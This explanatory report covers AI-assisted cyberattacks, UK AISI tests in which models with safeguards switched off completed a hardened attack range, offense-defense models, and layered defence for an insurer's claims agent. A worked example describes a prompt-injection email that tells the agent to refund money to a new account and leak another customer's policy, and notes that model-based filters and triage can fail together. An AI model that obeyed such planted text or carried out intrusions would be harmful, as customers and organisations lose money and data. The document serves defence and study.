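Attackers now exploit some newly published flaws within a day or two. Sophos reports that attackers exploited Ivanti Sentry within 24 hours after a working demonstration was published, and attacked LiteLLM, which connects software to language models, within 36 hours of disclosure. Neither case shows that AI was responsible, but CISA cited AI in June when it shortened its deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days.

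Underhill (2026), in *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises*, reported a security vendor's finding that AI had exploited weaknesses in companies' systems in as little as 16 minutes, the shortest published time. This is the vendor's fastest result, so it is a poor guide to a typical intrusion. The measured length of an attack also depends on when timing starts. The Binance thieves took nine days to get from the company's AI tool to its money, and then about four minutes to remove it.

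### More attacks at once

GAO's other recent case, in which an unskilled attacker used commercial AI services in February, was probably part of a campaign that Sophos describes. The campaign compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a more automated campaign, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Sophos calls this the closest publicly known case to a fully autonomous attack, but regards it as an anomaly.

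The agent frameworks the NCSC has seen since September search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. Attackers power them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The frameworks are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, but the NCSC warned that later versions may be stealthier.

AI may also be changing how attackers approach people. According to Sophos, *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, found that voice phishing had become the second most common way into a network, at 11 per cent of cases, while email phishing had fallen to 6 per cent. Mandiant also described attackers using language models to build rapport with individual victims. Each convincing phone call used to require a person, but criminals now advertise voice bots that make them. People still make such calls themselves, though,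 and the 11 per cent figure doesn't show how many cases involved bots.

Nobody has a good count of AI-assisted attacks, because investigators usually see the intrusion but not what the attacker used to prepare it. Sophos could examine the malware laboratory only because the attacker had left it on a device that Sophos could access, and it thinks there are more such cases than any security company can prove.

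### Less skill

The February campaign used AI to do the work of attacking firewalls in 55 countries. It is the clearest evidence that AI lets less capable people attack on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that AI lets them defeat good security, because the way in was through firewalls with weak passwords and no second login step.

Sophos found people on criminal forums selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and others who dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work. One recruiter was looking for a specialist in writing prompts, which suggests that using these tools well still takes some skill. Sophos also cites the security company GuidePoint, which found that less experienced ransomware groups used language models only in rudimentary ways.

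### New techniques

Sophos concluded that AI speeds up familiar operations and that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack is "limited rather than absent". Most of Sophos's cases predate the autumn rise in attacks, but the NCSC reached much the same view in November. It said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that best practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

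Attackers have little reason to develop new methods while old ones work. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real companies' systems during security evaluations. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

Some malware now uses a language model to generate commands while it runs. Sophos relays Mandiant's finding that PROMPTSTEAL, also known as LameHug, was the first state-sponsored malware confirmed to do this in a live operation. Mandiant linked the malware, which was used against Ukraine, to the Russian group APT28. The model wrote commands for exploring each computer the malware reached. Intruders have always explored the computers they reach, but commands generated by a model can differ each time, so scanners that look for known code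 are less useful. Unexpected connections to AI services become one of the few reliable signs of this kind of malware.

The best evidence that models can devise new techniques comes from a laboratory test published on 1 December.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. An early version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

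AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area.

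Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

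The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. All 12 runs succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, but even that would be very high for a network with no planted weakness. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to withstand attack for much longer.

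Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

- **Safeguards.** AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect public use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in tests that tried to get round its cyber safeguards, though an attacker can keep trying.
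- **Defenders.** The machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion.
- **Starting access.** A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped a layer.
- **Software.** A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September onwards.

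Real companies also differ from Zero Energy in ways that could help either side. Most use cloud services to manage logins, and many have old systems and forgotten accounts, none of which the range had. AISI said that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker or how much less skill the attacker would need. But it gave the agents only an objective, so an operator with an unrestricted model of this ability might need little expertise.

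The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can get through good preventive layers when nobody is watching, but it doesn't show whether a competent SOC would have stopped them. Cost would hardly discourage an attacker. At the median price, attacking 1,000 networks like this one would cost $168,000, and the attacker could run all the attacks at once.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a sharp improvement in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 17 per cent. Neither model solved any at the top difficulty level. In a separate test of complete attacks, which require a model to plan, adapt and recover from failed steps, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent for Sol to 59 per cent for Astra.

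### When the defence is fast enough

Suppose an intruder has just got into the insurer's network. Let *A* be the time the intruder needs to reach the customer database and copy it, and let *D*, *I* and *C* be the times the SOC needs to detect the intrusion, investigate it and contain it. The defence succeeds if

*D* + *I* + *C* < *A*.

The table compares three versions of the SOC. In the first two, a manager has to approve any action that cuts off an account or computer, and approval takes an hour.

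| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and containment approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 h | 10 min | 10 min |
| Investigation | 4 h | 30 min | 30 min |
| Containment | 1 h | 1 h | 5 min |
| **Total** | **7 h** | **1 h 40 min** | **45 min** |
| Attacker needs 3 h | Attacker wins | SOC wins | SOC wins |
| Attacker needs 1 h | Attacker wins | Attacker wins | SOC wins |

AI makes detection and investigation nine times as fast, but the whole response only about four times as fast because the approval still takes an hour. If the attacker also gets AI and needs only an hour, the approval alone takes as long as the attack, so even instant detection and investigation wouldn't let the SOC respond before the attacker finishes. The insurer has to shorten the approval, at least for actions that do little harm if mistaken.

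Sophos describes a worse version of this problem. An AI investigation recommends containment within minutes, but the customer's procedures require a change ticket and a maintenance window, and allow 48 hours for the work. Attackers exploited both Ivanti Sentry and LiteLLM in less than 48 hours.

Attackers have slow steps too. The Binance thieves had to pose as recruiters and persuade an engineer to open a file, and no model can make a person read an email sooner. Better models will therefore shorten the delay from some layers more than others. They shorten it when the only obstacle is a flaw that the attacker has to find, but if the insurer holds the first payment to any new bank account for 24 hours, the attacker still has to wait 24 hours.

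Average times can mislead, because an insurer that takes seven hours to respond would be in time for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy but too late for its fastest. If it responded in 1 hour 40 minutes, it would be in time for both, provided that it detected the intrusion. The timing model also treats the damage as happening at a single moment. A thief who copies records steadily for three hours does harm throughout, so the SOC reduces the harm by responding faster, even when it responds late.

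### The case that attackers gain more

An attacker who fails against 999 companies can still profit from the thousandth, but each company has to stop every attack on it. AI strengthens this advantage by reducing the effort each attempt takes, as the firewall campaign shows. The argument is much weaker inside a single network, because the attacker has to complete many steps there and one noticed alert can end the attack. If each of the 32 steps in an attack like The Last Ones had an independent 5 per cent chance of raising an alert that somebody acts on, the SOC would catch the intruder 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³²). This depends on somebody acting on the alerts, which nobody did on AISI's ranges.

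Attackers also face fewer restrictions on how they use AI. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued this in September in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. Martin reports that Chismon gave two reasons. First, attackers get a clear signal of success when an exploit works or malware contacts its owner, which suits automated tools, while a defender who changes a firewall rule may never learn whether it prevented anything. Second, defenders work on systems that people are using, where a bad patch can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so somebody has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

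Chismon's argument fits containment and patching, which both change live systems, better than it fits the search for flaws. A working exploit gives a defender as clear a signal as it gives an attacker, and a proof checker gives a better one. This may partly explain why AI has sped up finding flaws so much more than repairing them.

Organisations are also slow to adopt new tools, whereas attackers don't have to go through procurement or compliance review. Sophos cites a 2026 survey by the software company Splunk in which 40 per cent of security chiefs used generative AI in their work and only 6 per cent had AI agents in active use. Even if SOC agents work as well as their suppliers report, most companies didn't have them when AI-assisted attacks began to rise.

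### The case that defenders gain more

Defenders can study their own systems in ways that outsiders can't. The insurer has its own source code, logs and network plans, and it can attack a copy of its network, repair what it finds and try again. An attacker has only the real network and may lose access after a single mistake. In June, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) quoted Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, as saying that the UK government was using the latest models to find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. He didn't say how many flaws had been found or repaired. The model may cost the insurer only $168 for each practice attack, but AISI needed five months to build a realistic network for it to attack.

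Some defenders also get capable models first, as they did through Project Glasswing. How long this advantage lasts depends largely on when anyone can download a similar model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months overall and about seven on The Last Ones. In 2025 tests, AISI found a gap of six to ten months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so if the lag is four to seven months, a downloadable model able to solve Zero Energy would appear between about January and April 2027. AISI cautioned that the past gap may not predict how soon open models will match this spring's large advances, so it could take longer.

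A few months is not much time to fix vulnerabilities, as the unpatched ones from Glasswing show. Resold and stolen access to commercial models shortens defenders' lead further, although those models' safeguards still apply.

Early access helps only the organisations that have it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a six-month programme of subsidised models, training and support for defenders with small budgets, including local governments and open-source maintainers. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, argues that access to such tools will become part of the minimum standard of defence, and that the UK needs to avoid depending on the few companies that supply them. If that is right, a supplier could weaken many companies' defences at once by raising its prices or withdrawing a model.

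Defenders can share repairs. When one person patches a photo library, everyone who installs the patch is protected, and attackers lose a method that worked on all of them. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month. But attackers share tools too, and a patch can't fix a weak password or a forgotten key, which every company has to fix for itself. Shared repairs would have done little for the victims of the February campaign, even though software as a whole was becoming safer.

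### The transition and the long run

Official statements from this autumn suggest that AI's benefits to attackers are becoming visible. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws suppliers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The statements refer to different measures, and the NCSC published no figures. Some of the reported rise may come from investigators learning to recognise tools such as ARTEX. Even so, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects an unprecedented number of incidents in the coming months.

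Chismon expected attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term, which leaves open what happens later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe considered this question in their 2019 paper *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, using simple models of what happens as both sides of a conflict invest more. For attacks on software flaws, they found that growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender once investment is high enough.

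A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has *n* flaws, the attacker and the defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average there are

*np*(1 − *p*)

of these. With 100 flaws, the attacker has about one usable flaw if *p* is 1 per cent, 25 if *p* is 50 per cent, and one again if *p* is 99 per cent. When both sides are poor at searching, the attacker finds almost nothing. When both are excellent, the defender has already repaired nearly everything. Attackers do best in between, and a technology that improves both sides equally could take the world through that middle stage.

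The last few flaws still matter because one may be enough for an attack. At 99 per cent, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one usable flaw, which falls to about 10 per cent at 99.9 per cent.

Slow repair changes the result much more. Suppose defenders repair only a share *q* of the flaws they find before the attacker uses them. The average number of usable flaws becomes

*np*(1 − *qp*).

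The number of usable flaws starts to fall only when *p* passes 1/(2*q*). If *q* is a half or less, *p* can never pass that point, and the attacker's position keeps improving as both sides get better at searching. With *q* at a half, the 25 usable flaws become about 38, and the one usable flaw at *p* = 99 per cent becomes 50. Whether defenders eventually benefit therefore depends more on how quickly they repair flaws than on how well they find them.

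By this measure, some defenders are much closer to the favourable stage than others. Companies that own their code can repair it quickly, while volunteer maintainers face a growing queue of repairs. A large cloud provider might soon be safer than it was before AI. The insurer's twenty-year-old policy database, which perhaps nobody can patch, is getting steadily easier to attack.

In the simplified model, the two sides also search independently. If they use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first, because the defender will already have repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds. The simplified model also has a fixed number of flaws, whereas in practice programmers and their AI assistants add new code every day. If the new code adds flaws faster than defenders remove them, the number left for attackers can keep growing even when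 defenders find 99 per cent of those in the old code.

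## How organisations combine the layers

The insurer can't control how quickly attackers' tools improve, but it can make its safeguards work together. Different groups usually run them. A supplier trains the model, one team at the insurer sets the agent's permissions, and another reads the alerts. An attack can get through gaps between their safeguards even if each group does its job well.

### Who owns the model, the permissions and the monitoring

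The insurer rents its model, so the supplier controls the training and the release of new versions. The insurer still chooses which version to use, writes the standing instructions and sets the tests a version has to pass before it handles claims. The team that runs the claims agent is best placed to do this. A separate identity team should own the permissions, because people who want their agent to do more have a reason to give it more access. The SOC owns the monitoring. One named person also needs authority over the whole agent, including to switch it off at any hour.

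Otherwise, nobody may be responsible for a risk that crosses a boundary. At Cline, for example, someone who reviewed only the agent or only the publishing process could easily have missed the storage that the two shared.

The division of work between a company and its model supplier is less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, said that the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users still needed clarifying. The insurer can settle some of this in its contract, for example by requiring the supplier to give notice before changing the model and to staff a phone line during an attack.

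### One email through nine layers

Suppose a fraudster posing as a motor customer emails the insurer one night about a cracked windscreen. The email contains planted instructions for the AI agent to refund £180 to a new bank account and include another customer's policy details in its reply. A dagger (†) marks layers that run on models from the same supplier.

| Layer | What it should do | Evidence it leaves | What remains if it fails |
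|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter (LLM judge)† | Prevent: set the email aside for a clerk | Original email, verdict, filter version | The agent's model reads the planted text |
| Claims agent's model† | Prevent: register the claim and ignore the planted text | Full input and output, model version | The model requests the refund and the other policy |
| Action gate | Bound: refuse refunds to an account that isn't on file | Proposed action, rule applied, decision | The request goes on to the refund tool |
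| Agent's access token | Bound: allow a task that began with an email to register a claim, but not to pay or open other policies | Token's scope, any refusal | The agent can issue refunds and read other policies |
| Refund tool | Bound: hold the first payment to a new account for 24 hours | Pending payment, reference number | The £180 leaves at once |
| Output filter (fixed rules) | Prevent: block a reply that contains someone else's policy number | Blocked draft | The other customer's details leave the company |
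| Detection rules | Detect: raise an alert when the gate or a tool refuses the agent | Alert linked to the request | Nobody learns of the attempt |
| Triage assistant† | Detect: rank the alert high enough for an analyst to read | Ranking and stated reasons | The alert goes unread |
| Daily check of refunds against bills | Detect and repair: find money the insurer didn't owe and start recovering it | Mismatched records | The loss stands until an auditor finds it |

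If the input filter works, the other layers are not needed. If both the filter and the model fail, the gate blocks the refund and the token stops the agent from opening the other customer's policy. The insurer loses nothing, but it learns about the attack only if an analyst reads the alert.

The triage assistant is at particular risk of failing for the same reasons as the two layers that have just failed, because it runs on the same supplier's technology and, if the alert quotes the email, reads the same planted text. A faulty update from the supplier could also weaken all three at once. The insurer can avoid much of this risk by treating refused payments as serious alerts, which bypass the assistant.

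Fixed rules can share weaknesses too. The gate relies on the account on file, so it would allow the refund if the fraudster had already changed that account using the customer's stolen password. The 24-hour hold would still apply, because it covers any account the insurer has not paid before.

### How one finding changes the other layers

A refused refund should lead to changes beyond the gate. The claims-agent team can save the email as a test case and try variations of it on the filter and the model. The identity team can check whether the agent needs to request refunds when it works through the inbox. The SOC can search older emails for the same passage and check the agent's memory for a false note.

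A change that improves one layer can increase the load on another. Suppose customers complain about delays, so the filter's owner raises its threshold. The filter now sets aside ten honest emails a day instead of 100, but it misses 20 per cent of attacks instead of 5 per cent. Four times as many attacks reach the model and, if the model acts on the same share of them, four times as many harmful requests reach the gate. The filter's owner sees only the drop in complaints, so the owners of the other layers need to hear about the change beforehand and have a chance to object.

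### NIST's profile as a common plan

The Cyber AI Profile, the NIST draft that introduced Secure, Defend and Thwart, gives separate teams a common way to divide this work. Megas and colleagues arranged it in six tables, one for each of the Cybersecurity Framework's functions, from Govern to Recover. Each table lists the function's outcomes and shows side by side what each outcome involves for the three focus areas. The Govern table runs to about 20 pages and the Recover table to about six, partly because Govern has more outcomes.

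For some outcomes, AI changes very little. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, gives the example of encrypting stored data, because a company encrypts model weights the same way as anything else in storage. In such cases, the draft states that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

The monitoring outcome differs between the focus areas. Under Secure, the insurer would record the claims agent's tool calls. Under Defend, it would decide how far to trust the triage assistant, and under Thwart, it would prepare for faster and more convincing fraud.

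NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Some commenters objected that the phrase about standard practices was ambiguous and could hide risks particular to language models, such as prompt attacks and the theft of weights. NIST now prefers to write that it identified "no AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations". This is clearer, but under NIST's preferred definition, the new phrase would still mean that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient. A rejected alternative included a reminder to apply the programme's safeguards to AI components, their connections and their outputs. That reminder would have been useful to the insurer, whose email could cause a loss through those connections.

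NIST also proposed dropping the draft's priorities, which ran from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). Readers had found them unclear, and NIST argued that priorities differ between industries, may conflict with those in its other profiles and would soon be outdated. These are good reasons, but a small company that can afford only a few improvements would have to work out for itself which to make first.

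The profile is behind schedule. NIST had planned to release an initial public draft in 2026, but in mid-November it was still reviewing comments on the preliminary draft, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" is the government's new term for AI). Under NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025), the initial public draft will be followed by another workshop, and possibly a second public draft, before the final version. For now, companies that want to use the profile have only the December 2025 text.

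### Control overlays

The profile describes outcomes, but an engineer also needs to know which controls to set up. NIST catalogues security controls in SP 800-53, and a control overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. An overlay for agents might specify how the general requirement for least privilege applies to an agent's tools and memory.

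NIST plans control overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the development of AI systems. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026, but no finished overlay. The outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers the general method and predictive AI, so it could help the insurer secure a model that scores claims for fraud. The claims agent falls under the single-agent overlay, or under the multi-agent overlay when it passes work to the payments agent. Neither of these overlays has reached a public draft.

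### GAO's menu of options

On 20 November, GAO published its assessment of AI and cybersecurity for Congress. Its staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day expert meeting. This method is better suited to identifying what defenders struggle with than to measuring how well any tool works.

The experts had trouble judging the tools because there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Other obstacles they named were poor or sensitive data, the cost of the tools, a shortage of AI skills, and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems. Several also pointed to fragmented regulation and too little data sharing between organisations.

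GAO offered 16 policy options as a "menu of alternatives", without recommending any of them. Its policymakers include companies and standards bodies as well as legislators. Three of the options concern how much to rely on AI whose output is hard to predict:

- **Fallback.** Organisations would keep a rule-based alternative ready for critical security functions.
- **Authorisation.** A person would have to approve consequential actions that an AI initiates.
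- **Restriction.** Organisations would limit autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until somebody had certified it.

The first two let a company keep using AI, but the third could stop it for as long as certification takes. A certifier would need agreed criteria for evaluating the tools, which GAO's experts said were missing, so a temporary restriction could last for years.

Much also depends on which functions count as consequential. If closing an alert counts, the insurer would have to stop its triage assistant from closing alerts, and its analysts would again leave most of them unread. The case for restriction is stronger for disruptive actions such as disconnecting the payment system.

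### Which controls companies have

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research company. IBM sponsored and analysed the study, and it sells several of the products that the results favour. IBM (2026) reported in July that the study covered 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the breakdown of controls, based on 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions.

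| Control | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Technology for governing AI | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |
| Security for the identities of machines and agents in AI workflows | – | 46% |
| Access controls on AI models and data | – | 40% |
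| Coordination between AI governance and security teams | – | 19% |

Each year's study uses different organisations, so the declines don't show that any company dropped a control. The sample isn't random, and the researchers think it leans towards companies with well-developed security. The question behind the 19 per cent figure allowed several answers, so some of the other organisations may coordinate their teams but not have said so. Even so, most of these organisations lacked basic controls on their AI systems.

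Audits matter because a company can't protect an AI tool it doesn't know about. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the share of security incidents involving unapproved AI had more than doubled in a year, to 43 per cent. If a clerk at the insurer pastes customers' emails into a personal chatbot, none of the nine layers applies.

About a fifth of the organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reported that 92 per cent of these lacked proper access controls for AI. Since 40 per cent of all the organisations had such controls, these figures imply that about 4 per cent of those with access controls had an AI breach, compared with 32 per cent of those without. The real difference is probably smaller, because the 92 and 40 per cent figures may come from different questions and people are likely to judge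 their controls more harshly after a breach. The most common causes of AI breaches were weaknesses in connected software and misconfigured cloud systems, which each accounted for 27 per cent, and ordinary security work can address both.

Organisations have also adopted AI unevenly across security tasks. Half of the organisations used AI agents to hunt for or respond to threats, but only 18 per cent used them to find and manage vulnerabilities. If the balance between attack and defence depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws, many organisations have automated the less important work first.

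### What another layer costs

In one study, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security had an average breach cost of $4.00 million, against $5.93 million for those that used none, and dealt with breaches in 215 days instead of 280. Emerging Europe points out that the study doesn't account for how good each company's security already was. A company with skilled staff may both buy these tools and contain breaches quickly, so the difference of almost $2 million isn't a reliable estimate of what a buyer would save.

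The insurer can make a better estimate from its own figures. Suppose a second input filter would set aside 20 more legitimate emails a day, and a clerk takes five minutes to handle each. That is about 600 hours a year, or £12,000 at £20 an hour, not counting the price of the filter. If the action gate limits every fraudulent refund to £200, the filter would have to prevent about 60 successful frauds a year to cover the clerks' time alone.

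A firm limit on losses therefore makes the layers in front of it less valuable. However, the £200 limit does not protect customer records, so the filter might still be worth buying if it also stops emails meant to obtain them. GAO's options include evaluating AI security products for the value they add, which a buyer can judge only by considering what the existing layers already limit.

### When layers hide one another

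Critics of layered defence say that extra layers make a system harder to understand and can hide the ones that have stopped working. The breach study weakly supports the first point, since organisations with complex security systems had breach costs about $208,000 above the average. The support is weak because the researchers examined each factor separately, and large companies tend to have both complex systems and more to lose.

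When one layer fails, the others can keep the fault from being noticed. Suppose the insurer receives one attack a day. The filter misses 5 per cent of attacks, the model follows 1 per cent of those that reach it, and the gate wrongly allows 2 per cent of the resulting requests. If the layers fail independently, one attack in 100,000 succeeds, or about one every 274 years. If an update breaks the filter so that it stops nothing, one attack in 5,000 succeeds, or about one every 14 years. The insurer is then 20 times as exposed, but could go a decade without a loss that revealed the fault.

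Twenty staged attacks would reveal a broken filter in an afternoon, because a working filter would stop about 19 of them and a broken one would stop none. The staff have to check which layer stopped each attack, because if they record only whether any money left, the test will probably look like a complete success even when the filter is broken.

Staged emails are a poor way to test the gate. Of 1,000 sent to the inbox, about 50 would get past a working filter and the model would probably follow at most one, so the gate might never receive a harmful request. The insurer therefore also has to submit forbidden refund requests directly to the gate in a test system, as if an email had already deceived the model.

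These tests take staff time, which limits how many layers a company can sensibly run. If a filter repeatedly catches nothing that the others miss, the insurer can remove it and spare some honest customers a delay. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a payment limit, which may go unused for years before it prevents a loss the company couldn't afford.
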